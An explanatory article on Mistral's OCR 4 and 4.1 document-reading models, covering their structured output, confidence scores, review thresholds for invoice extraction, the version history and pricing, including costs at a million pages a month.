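# Mistral OCR 4: pricing, self-hosting and the European market for enterprise document processing

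## What Mistral released and which office work it is for

Mistral OCR 4 is an AI model for optical character recognition (OCR). It turns scanned pages, PDFs and office files into text and data that other software can use. The French company Mistral AI released it on 23 June 2026 and followed it within weeks with OCR 4.1, the current version. Most customers use the model through an API, which lets their own software send documents and receive the results. Enterprise customers can also arrange with Mistral to run it on servers they control.

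Mistral, founded in 2023, develops language models and sells them mainly to businesses and public bodies. Many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them under a published licence. Its largest model, which it presented in October 2026 in *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, has a trillion parameters, while OCR 4 is a small model built for a single task.

### Paperwork in the back office

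Back-office work is the administration behind a company's dealings with its customers, and much of it consists of moving facts from documents into databases. A clerk copies the number, date and amounts from a supplier's PDF invoice into the accounting system. A lawyer searches a folder of scanned contracts for the ones that renew in March. An insurer handling a car accident has to bring together photographs of the damage, a handwritten report and the policy before it pays. Banks must establish who their customers are ("know your customer", or KYC) and watch for money laundering. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, told VentureBeat in December 2025 that much of this work in retail banks still happens on paper. Archives may also hold decades of records that nobody can search.

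These jobs are slow because an accounting system accepts structured data, meaning values in predefined rows and columns, while letters, scans and contracts are unstructured, with facts in no fixed place. When Mistral launched its first OCR model in March 2025, it estimated that 90% of business information is unstructured, VentureBeat reported. That is a seller's estimate of its own market, though few people who have worked in a claims department would find it implausible.

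The European Patent Office uses a Mistral model on documents of this kind. Some patent documents reached the office in a form that computers could not search, and they were full of formulas, chemical structures and tables. The office announced in March that it and Mistral had spent three months fine-tuning an OCR model (training it further) on selected patent data and had then connected it to the office's systems (EPO, 2026). Mistral AI's *From PDFs to structured output* (2026) reports a throughput of 400,000 pages a day, with fewer than 1% of characters wrong, and a lead time that fell from as much as five days to a few minutes. These are the vendor's figures, and they describe a model that was trained specially for patents and was in service before OCR 4 came out, so a company with a mix of invoices and delivery notes cannot expect the same of the standard product.

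Mistral AI intends OCR 4 only for reading documents. Its launch post rules out medical diagnosis, legal judgment, high-stakes financial decisions and safety-critical systems. A hospital may use OCR 4 to extract a patient's history from a scanned form, for example, but not to diagnose the patient.

### How software reads a page

David Shepard and two colleagues built the first commercial OCR machine in the 1950s. *Reader's Digest* became the first major customer, followed by banks, telephone companies and oil firms. According to ActuIA, the classic method analyses the shapes of letters and symbols and transcribes them. This method causes errors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) tested two widely used programs, Tesseract and EasyOCR, and found that they broke words in the wrong place, confused one character with another and scrambled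 multi-column pages.

Some PDFs don't need OCR. A file exported from a word processor usually contains its text as data, which a simple program can copy out. The same program can't extract text from a scan that is only a picture of a page. Organisations tend to have both kinds in the same folder.

Document parsing is the wider task of recovering a page's structure (headings, tables, reading order) as well as its text. The traditional method is a pipeline, a chain of separate models. *MDPBench* (2026), a test of document parsing across many languages, lists the usual steps: layout detection, text detection, text recognition, table and formula recognition, and reading order prediction. Each model works from the previous model's output. If the layout model cuts a table in half, the table model receives two halves and cannot use the original page to rejoin them. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) names this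 spread of errors, along with the loss of visual context, as the main weakness of the approach.

A vision-language model, by contrast, is a neural network trained on images and text together. It takes a picture of a page and writes out the contents piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes an answer. The output is often Markdown, a plain-text notation that marks headings, lists and tables with ordinary characters. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how such models handle the wording, layout, tables and reading order jointly. Because the model processes the whole page, it can use the rest of a sentence to work out a smudged word.

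The same habit can lead it to write a word that is not there. Given an illegible scrawl, a shape-matching program tends to produce obvious garbage, while a language model may produce fluent but wrong text, known as hallucination. The fluent error is worse for an accounts department, which will notice an amount that reads "1?9,~0" but may well pay a wrong amount that reads "149.50". When the first Mistral OCR appeared in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison passed on Alexander Doria's observation that it could invent text when it could not make out handwriting. Willison also asked whether such a model might obey instructions written in a document. Sophia Yang of Mistral answered that it "should be robust" against this and invited people to look for counter-examples. Both points concern a version that Mistral has since replaced several times, but they apply to all models of this type.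 *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* reports that whole-page models trained only on worked examples often get noticeably worse on unfamiliar page designs, on languages with little training data, and on charts and chemical formulas.

A single model for the whole page does not clearly beat a pipeline. In July 2026 the top three systems on OmniDocBench v1.6, a public leaderboard for document parsing, were still pipelines, until *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) reported a higher score from a single compact model. General-purpose vision-language models did poorly in the comparison on historical sources. The best of them reached 47.76% on a measure of character accuracy, far below the conventional programs, and on some documents another produced more wrong characters than there were characters in the text. Marker, a tool built for document parsing, came close to perfect on the same material.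 Training on documents seems to matter more than whether the system is a single model or a pipeline.

In its launch post, Mistral calls OCR 4 small and focused but does not describe its architecture. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry for the model, *mistral-ocr-4-0*, lists a context window and a cap on output tokens (fragments of words), which are specifications of a language model. OCR 4 therefore probably belongs to the whole-page type, and a buyer should assume that it can make that type's mistakes, which look plausible.

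### Why search systems and agents need the page's structure

OCR 4 divides a page into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and signatures, and labels each with its type. It also gives each block a bounding box, the coordinates of the rectangle it occupies on the page. This keeps information that a plain text file may lose, such as the position by which a reader recognizes the total on an invoice. The model can also attach confidence scores, its own estimates of how likely its reading is to be right, so that software can flag doubtful results for a person to check against the original.

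One large use for this structure is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of getting a chatbot to answer from a company's own files. The software cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. When an employee asks a question, it finds the passages that seem relevant and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. A program that cuts every thousand characters will eventually split a table, and the language model may then receive figures without the column headings that explain them. With labelled blocks, the program can keep the table whole and leave out the page footers. The bounding boxes let the application highlight the exact lines on the original page that an answer came from, so the employee can check them. Mistral's own open-source software for building such systems, Search Toolkit, takes OCR 4's output directly.

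AI agents need the structure even more. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as filling in a form or processing an invoice, instead of only answering a question. The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026) puts the difference in terms of a contract: a chatbot can summarise it, whereas an agent has to file it, and for that the software must be able to tell a signature from a sub-total. An agent that sends back unsigned contracts can look for a block of the type "signature". (Finding one does not establish that the right person signed.)

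### The releases, from OCR to OCR 4.1

Mistral has released five versions of Mistral OCR in sixteen months. The dates below come from Mistral AI's *Changelog*.

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| OCR | 6 March 2025 | Text, tables, equations and images from PDFs and scans |
| OCR 2 | 22 May 2025 | Annotations, which return content in a structure that the customer defines |
| OCR 3 | 18 December 2025 | Better reading of handwriting, forms and complex tables |
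| OCR 4 | 23 June 2026 | Bounding boxes for paragraphs, and block types |
| OCR 4.1 | 16 July 2026 | Confidence scores for whole blocks |

The annotations introduced in May 2025 are part of Document AI, the paid layer Mistral sells on top of OCR for customers who want an invoice returned as named fields instead of a page of text. OCR 3 mainly improved accuracy, but press reports differed on what Mistral had claimed. The Decoder reported that the new version beat its predecessor in 74% of cases, while VentureBeat reported the same figure as a win rate against competing products.

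Mistral released OCR 4.1 on 16 July, 23 days after OCR 4. Mistral AI's *OCR 4.1* page lists the same paragraph boxes and block labels as the previous version, plus block-level scores. Mistral first offered it as a "Public Preview", which Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy* defines as a near-final stage in which the company may still update a model silently. Mistral declared it generally available on 31 August, after which silent updates stop. But the general names "mistral-ocr-latest" and "mistral-ocr-4" had pointed to the new version since its release, so customers whose software used either name ran a preview for six weeks, perhaps without knowing it.

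Customers who had asked for version 4.0 by its exact name had to switch models when Mistral retired it on 30 September, 99 days after its launch. The changelog entry announcing the retirement is dated 29 September. Mistral recommended 4.1 as the replacement and kept the price the same. The short life of 4.0 is a problem for organisations that must validate software before using it on medical or financial records, because test results for 4.0 do not automatically hold for 4.1. The changelog shows no further OCR release up to 22 October, and OCR 4.1 was still the latest OCR model in Mistral's documentation on 2 December 2026.

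### How The Next Web presented the launch

The Next Web, a technology news site, covered OCR 4 on 24 June, the day after its release. It describes the model as a cheap document reader that companies can run on their own servers, and as Mistral's attempt to win back-office work from enterprises. According to the article, OCR 4 returns a map of the page instead of the clean text that older systems produced. The article calls self-hosting the main feature for European buyers, since banks, hospitals and governments can keep sensitive documents in-house. It also notes that Mistral sells the model through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which fits a little oddly with the company's image as the European alternative to American AI.

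This is a fair summary of the offer, but it makes the product sound newer than it was. Mistral had promised self-hosting with its first OCR model in March 2025. Confidence scores, which The Next Web counts among three new features, had arrived earlier in 2026, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry. The same entry describes paragraph-level bounding boxes as "table stakes" in enterprise OCR, so Mistral was catching up with its competitors on that feature. The article also says the financial-research firm Rogo found accuracy similar to its old provider's at roughly an eighth of the cost. In Mistral's launch post, however, Rogo's engineer compares OCR 4 with the "leading agentic document parsers" on a set of chart-heavy financial questions and does not mention an old provider.

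The Next Web is more careful about quality, noting that Mistral calls its own benchmark scores "directional" and produced all the competitors' scores in-house. It puts more trust in the blind comparison, in which human annotators preferred OCR 4 to rival systems 72% of the time on average. That trust is reasonable up to a point, though Mistral also assembled the documents for that test. The Next Web leaves open whether structured output, low cost and self-hosting can together win customers from Google and Amazon.

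An organisation considering the model for its paperwork has three claims to test. Mistral claims a low price of $4 per 1,000 pages, or $2 in batch mode (processing without an immediate answer), but the cost that matters to the buyer is that of a finished record, including staff time spent on corrections. Mistral also claims that customers can keep control of their data, which depends on where the model runs, who operates the servers and which countries' laws apply to them. Finally, it claims that the model reads documents more accurately than its rivals do, which a buyer can judge only by testing on pages like its own.

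## Turning scanned pages into business records

In an invented example, an accounts department scans a one-page paper invoice from a French stationery supplier. The supplier charges €980 for 40 boxes of paper and €560 for eight toner cartridges, which makes €1,540 before tax. VAT at 20% adds €308, so the total is €1,848. The accounting system needs seven values from this page: the supplier's name, the invoice number, the date, the pre-tax amount, the VAT, the total and the bank account to pay.

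### The request and the response

The company's software sends the scan to Mistral's API as an uploaded file, a web address that the API can open, or encoded data inside the request. Mistral AI's developer guide, *Document AI OCR processor*, gives a limit of 50 MB and 1,000 pages per uploaded file. The request also names the model. A company that has tested its process on version 4.1 is better off requesting "mistral-ocr-4-1" than "mistral-ocr-latest", which switches to each new version.

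The response arrives as JSON, a text format in which every value has a name. For each page, it contains the page number, the dimensions in pixels and the text in Markdown. Tables appear inside the text unless the customer asks for them separately, in either Markdown or HTML, the language of web pages. HTML suits complicated tables because it can represent merged cells. The model leaves a placeholder in the text for each separate table, and the customer's software has to replace it with the table.

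Headers and footers need care. Many invoices print the supplier's bank details at the foot of the page, and by default the model keeps them in the main text. If the customer switches on separate footers, these details move to another part of the response, and a program that reads only the main text will miss them.

### Blocks and bounding boxes

A customer's software has to set the include_blocks option to "true" to find out where items are on the page. Mistral AI wrote in its launch post that every request "always" returns bounding boxes, block types and confidence scores, but the developer guide shows that customers must ask for them. Models older than OCR 4 accept the option but return an empty list, so a program that calls one by mistake gets no error message.

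Each block comes with a type, the coordinates of two corners and the content, and the blocks follow the reading order. There are 13 types: text (an ordinary paragraph), title, list, table, image, equation, caption, code, references, aside_text (a sidebar or marginal note), header, footer and signature. For the stationery invoice, on a page 1,654 pixels wide and 2,339 high, part of the result might look like this:

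| Type | Top left (x, y) | Bottom right (x, y) | Content | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| header | 120, 90 | 760, 210 | Supplier's name and address | 0.98 |
| title | 120, 330 | 620, 390 | Invoice 2026-0417 | 0.97 |
| table | 120, 620 | 1530, 1180 | Paper €980, toner €560 | 0.96 |
| text | 980, 1230 | 1530, 1420 | Net €1,540, VAT €308, total €1,348 | 0.71 |
| footer | 120, 2180 | 1530, 2280 | Bank account number | 0.95 |

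The total is wrong. A crease runs through the first 8, and the model has read it as a 3.

The block types describe only layout. There is no "total" or "invoice number" type, so the accounting system receives the fourth row as an ordinary paragraph.

The boxes are also coarse, since each one surrounds a whole paragraph or table. This is enough for most citations. With the table highlighted, an employee who wants the price of the toner will find the right line in a second or two.

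Redaction (blacking out personal or confidential details before sharing a document) is harder. The software can search the text for an account number and cover the block that contains it, but this also hides anything else in the block, such as delivery terms. Covering only the number requires another tool that can locate single words on the image. If the model misreads a name, a search for that name won't find it and it stays visible, so a person should check redacted pages before sharing them.

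Microsoft Azure promotes the block types as a way to answer true-or-false questions, such as whether a contract has a signature. Mistral's guide defines a signature block as a "region" whose content is the signer's name if legible and otherwise empty. This leaves unclear whether a blank signature line also produces a block. If it does, an unsigned contract and one signed illegibly would give the same result, so a legal department should test a few unsigned contracts first.

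### Confidence at page, block and word level

A second option, confidence_scores_granularity, controls which confidence scores are returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The setting "page" returns the average and lowest scores for the page. The setting "word" adds a score for every word, including those in tables. OCR 4.1 introduced the setting "block", which adds the average and lowest scores for each block's content and a score for the block type. Blocks without text, such as photographs, have only the block-type score. A request can return word scores or block scores but not both.

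Average scores are of little use for invoices. If a page has 300 words with a score of 0.99 and one amount with a score of 0.40, the average is still 0.988. The lowest score in the block that holds the amounts is far more informative, which makes the 4.1 addition practical. Software can ignore a low score for a faint slogan in the letterhead but react to the same score among the totals. With word scores, a developer has to work out which block a word belongs to, because each score comes with the word's position in the text but no coordinates.

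Customers may not get confidence scores from every seller. In May, a month before OCR 4 came out, Vu (2026) reported in *Azure Mistral OCR API does not support confidence_scores_granularity parameter*, a post on a Microsoft forum, that the Azure version of Mistral OCR rejected requests for scores. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that it did not offer them. Opper, which sells access to models from several developers, lists page and word scores for OCR 4.1 but no block scores. A company that plans its review process around these scores should send a test request through the service it intends to buy.

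### Plain extraction or Document AI

Mistral calls the output described so far pure extraction. The company still has to write a program that finds the seven values in it, for example by looking for the word "total" and taking the number beside it. This works well for a few regular suppliers whose invoices never change. With several hundred suppliers, some of whom write "amount payable" or "montant dû", the company has to write and maintain many more rules.

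Document AI does this step for the customer. The company adds a schema to the same request, which is a list of the fields it wants and the kind of value each should hold. It can attach a description to a field ("total including tax, as printed") and a general instruction for the whole document. A second model then fills in the schema. At launch this was mistral-small-2603, also known as Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose language model that Mistral AI had released in March 2026. (Companies that host the OCR model themselves should ask whether the second model comes with it.)

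According to Mistral AI's *Annotations*, the developer guide to this feature, the second model receives the OCR text and the first eight images that the OCR model has cut out of the document, but not images of the full pages. An earlier version of the guide described a different method for PDFs and scans, in which the second model worked from images of all the pages, independently of the OCR. The two models might then have disagreed about the creased total, and the disagreement would have been a warning. Now the second model gets "€1,348" as text and cannot check it against the page. It might notice that the sum is wrong and change it to €1,848, which is correct here, but it could just as easily "correct" a supplier's mistake that the clerk ought to see.

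The limit of eight images affects long files. If an insurance claim contains twenty photographs of a damaged car, the model that fills in the claim form gets at most eight of them. Mistral offers a separate option, with its own schema, that sends every image to a vision model individually.

The second model can also make mistakes when the OCR text is perfect, for example by putting the right characters in the wrong field. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a paper from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested general vision-language models on invoices and advertising order forms. In one case the model confused a document's sender with its recipient, and in another it gave the time of printing as the date of issue. Its reported confidence was about 95% in both cases.

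A schema may also lead a model to invent values. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) explains that a model asked to fill a fixed set of fields is under pressure to complete them all, so it tends to supply plausible values for fields that the document lacks. For example, it may make up an order number for an invoice that has none. The customer can reduce this risk, but probably not eliminate it, by allowing fields to stay empty and describing when they should.

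Tiwari (2026), in *mistral doc ai 2505 gives null in the data annotation schema*, reported that the model sometimes returned no filled-in schema for PDFs that each contained five or six handwritten transport forms, although the OCR text was fine. A Microsoft moderator suspected that the schema, which described a single form, did not fit a file with several, or that the output had exceeded the length limit. This was the 2025 model on Azure, but an accounts department that scans a stack of invoices into one file could meet the same problem. It should split the file first or define the schema as a list. An empty result is at least easier to notice than an invented order number.

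Mistral documents confidence scores for pages, blocks and words, but none for the fields that Document AI fills in. To score a field, the software has to find its value in the OCR text and use the score for that text. Jin and colleagues use a similar search in their own system, which converts dates and amounts to a common format and then looks for the value among the words on the page. They treat a missing value as strong evidence of an error, and the origin of a value that appears several times as ambiguous. The OCR score covers only the reading of the characters, so a clearly printed date in the wrong field will still score highly.

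### Sending doubtful totals to a person

Companies usually set a threshold score. The software accepts values that score above it and sends the rest to a clerk for review. Bounding boxes speed up the review because they let the screen show the relevant part of the scan beside the extracted text. Mistral AI's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a worked example for developers, includes a program that colours words red below 60%, orange from 60% to 80% and yellow from 80% to 95%. The wrong total on the stationery invoice, which scored 0.71, would be orange. Mistral does not link these colours to any error rate, so a company should test the cut-offs before adopting them as thresholds.

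In a hypothetical example, a company processes 10,000 invoices and the model misreads 200 totals, or 2%. A threshold flags 800 totals for review.

| | Flagged | Accepted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread totals | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct totals | 650 | 9,150 | 9,800 |
| All totals | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

If the clerks correct every error they are shown, 50 wrong totals remain among the 9,200 unchecked invoices, or about 0.54%. The clerks have checked 8% of the invoices and caught three quarters of the errors, finding one error for every five or six totals checked.

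A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but each extra error would take more checking to find. Suppose it flags 2,000 totals, including 180 of the misread ones. That leaves 20 errors in the 8,000 accepted totals, or 0.25%. The clerks check another 1,200 totals and find 30 more errors, or one in 40. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong payment and of the clerks' time.

The same threshold can perform quite differently at another company, since a score of 0.95 does not by itself mean that 95 out of 100 such readings are right. Kumar trained a program to estimate the probability that each field extracted by a language model was correct. These estimates were off by an average of about 20 percentage points on invoices and 24 on receipts, though they still ranked the fields fairly well, with doubtful ones mostly at the bottom. Adjusting the estimates using receipts with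 known answers reduced the average gap on receipts to 2.5 points. Mistral's scores may be better or worse than this, but a buyer cannot know without checking them against correct answers for its own documents.

Most accounts departments already have the material for a test set: old invoices with totals that somebody has approved. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold for accepting values on one set of documents, then testing it once on another. Adjusting the threshold after each of several tests would fit it to the test documents. The paper also advises reporting the share of values accepted along with their accuracy, because a system can reach almost any accuracy by accepting very few values. The test set needs to be large, because even if a company finds no errors among 500 accepted totals, the true error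 rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

Published results for such systems are weaker than they first appear. Kumar sent the least certain 20% of fields to review, and 99.1% of the rest were correct, compared with 73.3% of all fields before any review. But the test set had only 267 fields, so the 99.1% reflects about two errors among some 214 accepted values. Jin and colleagues could accept between 49% and 72% of fields automatically, compared with at most 7% when using the models' own stated confidence. But they permitted a 10% error rate, which is too high for any accounts department. At 5%, the share fell to 28% on real invoices. Both systems also combined dozens of signals and used general-purpose models to extract the values, so a buyer of OCR 4.1 who relies on one score should not expect the same results.

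### Errors that the score does not catch

The 50 wrong totals in the example got through because the model was confident about them. *VERDICT* (2026), a paper on tracing extracted values back to the page, points out that hallucinated text can also score highly, because a model may be confident of an answer it didn't get from the image. Most French invoices charge VAT at 20%, for instance, so a model may well read a smudged "10%" as "20%" and give it a high score. One test for this replaces the image with a blank and measures whether the confidence stays high.

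Raising the threshold doesn't help much with errors of this kind, because thousands of correct values have similar scores. Querying the same model again doesn't help much either. Jin and colleagues queried each document five times and found that the model often repeated the same wrong value. Agreement between two different models was a much better sign that a value was correct. Kumar likewise found that confidence scores from a separate OCR program predicted errors slightly better than the language model's own probabilities did. OCR 4.1 supplies both the text and the score, so a company that wants an independent check has to pay for another product.

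Software can catch some misread figures with arithmetic. On the stationery invoice, the items add up to €1,540, and adding €308 gives €1,848, so the software can reject a total of €1,348 even if the model gives it a score of 0.99. It can also compare the total with the purchase order. International bank account numbers (IBANs) contain two check digits calculated from the rest of the number, so a single misread digit makes the calculation fail.

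The arithmetic checks can't catch a wrong date or supplier name, or a wrong amount on an invoice that shows only one. Jin and colleagues found that rules of this sort added little in their tests, because the wrong values were usually well-formed and the documents had no numbers with check digits. They expect the rules to be more useful on trade orders that contain IBANs. The remaining safeguard is to have a clerk check a random sample of accepted invoices every month. This is slow, but it can reveal high-confidence errors that the rules miss, and it shows whether the threshold still works after a supplier redesigns its forms or Mistral replaces the model.

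### Uses that Mistral rules out

Mistral describes OCR 4 as a document-understanding model and "not a decision-maker". In its launch post, Mistral excludes medical diagnosis, legal judgment, high-stakes financial decisions, safety-critical systems, raw audio and video, and any processing that requires an immediate answer. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy*, which covers all its products, also forbids using them to give professional advice, including investment advice and legal counsel, without proper qualification.

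In the same post Mistral recommends OCR 4 for invoice processing and compliance checks, and names law, finance and healthcare as suitable fields. The two lists are compatible as long as the model only reads the documents and a person makes the decisions. That distinction is less clear in accounts payable. If the software pays every invoice that scores above the threshold, the model's reading in practice determines how much the company pays. Mistral does not define "high-stakes" or name an amount, so the company using the model has to set its own rules. It could require a person to approve every payment above €5,000 and every payment to a new bank account, whatever the score.

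## Working out what it costs

Mistral's *Pricing* lists OCR 4.1 at $4 per 1,000 pages and Document AI, which returns the fields a customer specifies, at $5. The $2 starting price for OCR 4 is the batch price, which applies only when the customer can wait for the results. In euros, Mistral AI charges €3.50 per 1,000 plain pages and €4.38 per 1,000 "annotated" pages, which are those processed through Document AI.

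Mistral does not quote a batch price for Document AI. The FAQ in Mistral's *Pricing* describes the 50% batch discount as a general rule, which would make the price $2.50, but a buyer should confirm this before budgeting for it. According to the same FAQ, companies that run Mistral's models commercially on their own servers need a separate licence, so these per-page prices do not apply to them.

Mistral bills OCR by the page and most of its other models by the token. This makes the cost easy to predict, since a page with a dense table costs the same as a two-line letter. The price list has no exception for blank pages, so an office that scans both sides of every sheet could be paying twice for its single-sided letters. Removing the blank backs before sending the file would avoid the extra charge.

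The extra dollar for Document AI pays mainly for the second model, which was Mistral Small 4 at launch. Mistral also sells that model separately, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. If a page contains 1,000 tokens of text, the schema and instructions add 500, and the answer takes 200, sending the OCR text to Mistral Small 4 directly would cost about 35 cents per 1,000 pages instead of a dollar. On a million pages a month this would save about $650, which would not pay for many hours of a developer's time. Running the second step separately may still appeal to a company that wants to use a different model for it.

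The price list also includes OCR at $3 per 1,000 pages as part of Libraries, a document store for AI agents. Indexing costs another $1 per million tokens and each lookup costs a cent, so this is no bargain. For 1,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each, OCR and indexing cost $4 before any lookups.

### Four times the price in fifteen months

The Decoder reported that the first Mistral OCR cost $1 per 1,000 pages in March 2025, or half that in batch mode. Mistral's documentation pages, *OCR* (2025) and *OCR 3*, give the prices of the next two versions.

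| Version | Released | Plain pages, per 1,000 | Annotated pages, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | March 2025 | $1 | not available |
| OCR 2 | May 2025 | $1 | $3 |
| OCR 3 | December 2025 | $2 | $3 |
| OCR 4 and 4.1 | June and July 2026 | $4 | $5 |

The standard price doubled twice, the second time after only six months. Batch mode now costs what OCR 3 cost for immediate results. The price has risen most for customers who need only plain text, while annotated pages cost two thirds more than in May 2025.

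Whether OCR 4's paragraph boxes and block types are worth another $2 per 1,000 pages depends on the job. An accounts department that sends doubtful totals to a clerk can use them every day, but an archive that only wants to make old letters searchable has little use for paragraph coordinates.

That archive may not have to pay for them. Mistral still lists OCR 3 as generally available at $2 per 1,000 pages, the price VentureBeat reported at launch, with a 50% batch discount. The resulting batch price of $1 is a quarter of the standard price of OCR 4.1. The archive should first compare the two versions on its own letters. It should also finish the job soon, because Mistral can retire old versions at short notice, as it did with OCR 4.0.

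A company whose software asks for "mistral-ocr-latest" has the opposite problem, since each new version presumably brings its new price with it.

The increases contrast with the general trend in AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark test has fallen about 13-fold a year. If document reading had followed that trend, the quality that cost $1 in March 2025 would have cost about 4 cents by June 2026.

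The two figures measure different things, though. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model from any company that reaches a fixed score, while Mistral's price history follows one company's newest product, which improves with each version. Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks also cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, but not document reading, and they warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

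OCR 3 is the same model that Mistral launched in December 2025, so its list price allows a rough comparison at constant quality. That price has not fallen. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance usually falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, and they suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Mistral gave no reason for the increase when it launched OCR 4, which it describes as small and cost-efficient to run. The higher price therefore probably has more to do with what Mistral thinks customers will pay than with its computing costs, although it has not published those costs. A buyer who expects competition to bring prices down has reason to be wary of committing to $4 for several years.

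### The bill for a million pages a month

A million pages a month is the workload of a large insurer or a public archive. These are the monthly bills at list price:

| Arrangement | Per 1,000 pages | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Batch mode | $2.00 | $2,000 |
| Standard | $4.00 | $4,000 |
| Standard, through a regional endpoint | $4.40 | $4,400 |
| Document AI | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Enterprise APIs, if they include OCR | $7.00 | $7,000 |

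Most companies have far fewer pages to process. An accounts department with 10,000 one-page invoices a month would pay $40 at the standard price. It could save $20 of that by switching to batch mode, but an hour of a developer's work on the switch would cost more.

The third row of the table is for a regional endpoint, an API address that processes requests in a chosen region, either the EU or the US. Mistral charges 10% extra for this, but its *Regional inference* applies the surcharge to several kinds of tokens and does not mention OCR pages. The best evidence that the surcharge covers them comes from a reseller, Opper, whose *Mistral OCR 4.1* lists the model at $0.004 a page when the region is not fixed and $0.0044, exactly 10% more, when Mistral processes the page in the EU. $4,400 is therefore the sensible figure to budget for, but a large customer should get it confirmed in writing.

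For some buyers, keeping the processing in the EU adds much more than 10% to the cost. Mistral does not offer batch mode on its regional endpoints, so a company that could have waited for its results also loses the batch discount. Its bill rises from $2,000 to $4,400.

The last row is less certain. Mistral offers "Enterprise APIs" with regional controls, higher usage limits, premium support and service guarantees at 75% above list price on "select APIs", but does not say whether OCR is one of them. Mistral's *Priority Tier* describes a service that carries the same premium, moves a customer's requests ahead of others at busy times and guarantees 99.5% uptime. That page covers "completion requests", which software sends to a language model to get text back, and applies the premium to tokens. OCR requests go to a different part of the API, so the service probably doesn't include them, but Mistral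 sets it up for each customer and model individually, so a buyer can ask. Few back offices would need it anyway, because invoices can usually wait an hour if the service is down.

### Which work can wait for batch mode

Standard requests return results in seconds to minutes. In batch mode, the customer submits many documents as one job, which Mistral processes over 24 hours. A job times out after 24 hours by default, but the customer can set any limit from one hour to one week, according to Mistral's API reference. For fewer than 10,000 requests, the customer can send all the documents in a single call. Larger jobs need a separate file that lists the requests, according to a worked example from Mistral.

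Archives are the obvious candidates, because their documents are rarely needed urgently and a failed job can be run again the next day. The same goes for loading a company's existing files into a search system for the first time, or rereading old documents after a change of model.

Ordinary supplier invoices can usually wait too, since many are not due for 30 days. The company can submit each day's scans in the evening, and if the job has finished by morning, the clerks can start checking the doubtful totals. Mistral does not promise to finish by then and gives no uptime guarantee for batch mode. A department that pays its suppliers every Friday should therefore submit the last invoices before Thursday night, early enough to resend any missing pages at the standard price.

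A bank can't use batch mode when a customer opening an account online has just uploaded a proof of address, and an insurer can't use it when an employee on the phone with a driver needs to see the accident report. Batch mode is often a poor fit for AI agents too, because reading the document tends to be the first of several steps and the later ones have to wait for it.

Most large organisations have both urgent and non-urgent pages to process. If 70% of the million pages can wait, those cost $1,400 at the batch rate and the rest cost $1,200, for a total of $2,600.

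### What it costs to check the results

The cost of finished paperwork includes retries, checks and the person who signs off, and it probably falls much more slowly than the cost of the AI itself. A reader called Mira made this point about finished work in general, in a comment below Roodman and Bye's article.

Suppose that 2% of the million monthly pages each need one minute of review by a clerk who costs $30 an hour. Review then takes 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours, a month. That is roughly two full-time jobs and costs $10,000, two and a half times the standard software bill. These assumptions are illustrative, and each company should use its own figures.

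Each review costs 50 cents, as much as running 125 pages through the model. The total therefore depends heavily on how many pages the software flags:

| Pages reviewed | Review | Software at the standard price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | $4,000 | $6,500 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $4,000 | $14,000 |
| 8% | $40,000 | $4,000 | $44,000 |

Review and software cost the same when the clerks check 0.8% of pages. The 8% in the last row is the share of invoice totals that the first threshold flagged in the earlier 10,000-invoice example, so it is not an extreme case. Batch mode would save $2,000 in every row, which is nearly a third of the total cost in the first row but less than 5% in the last.

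The same hourly rate can be used to choose between the two thresholds in that example. With the first, clerks check 800 totals at a cost of $400, and 50 wrong ones get through. With the stricter one, they check 2,000 at a cost of $1,000, and 20 get through. The company would pay $600 more to avoid 30 wrong totals, or $20 each, so the stricter threshold is worth it if a wrong total costs more than that to put right. At the clerks' rate, $20 pays for 40 minutes of work. Paying the stationery supplier €500 too little could easily take that long to sort out, because someone has to answer a reminder, make a second payment and correct the accounts. An overpayment that nobody notices costs the company the full amount overpaid. The software bill for all 10,000 invoices is $40, so it hardly matters to this decision.

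Whether OCR 4.1 is worth its higher price than OCR 3 also depends on labour costs. It costs $2,000 more per million pages, as much as 4,000 minutes of review. If clerks check 20,000 pages with either version, OCR 4.1 recovers the extra cost once it saves them 12 seconds a page. Bounding boxes could plausibly save that much time in a 40-page contract, where finding the right clause takes up most of a one-minute check. The saving may be smaller on a one-page invoice, where the total is easy to find. The company could also recover the $2,000 if OCR 4.1's block scores let it skip 4,000 unnecessary checks.

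By the same arithmetic, a rival product that costs $2 less per 1,000 pages saves nothing if it sends four more of those pages to a clerk.

Comparisons of software prices leave all of this out. The programming site PyImageSearch wrote that OCR 3, at $1 per 1,000 pages in batch mode, undercut older providers by up to 97%. It also advised having people check financial data, and a company that does so will save far less than 97% of its invoice-processing costs.

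### Rogo's claim of an eightfold saving

In its launch post, Mistral AI quotes Aidan Donohue, an AI engineer at Rogo, as finding "equivalent accuracy at roughly 8x lower cost and 17x lower latency" than the "agentic document parsers" in Rogo's test. Latency is the software's response time.

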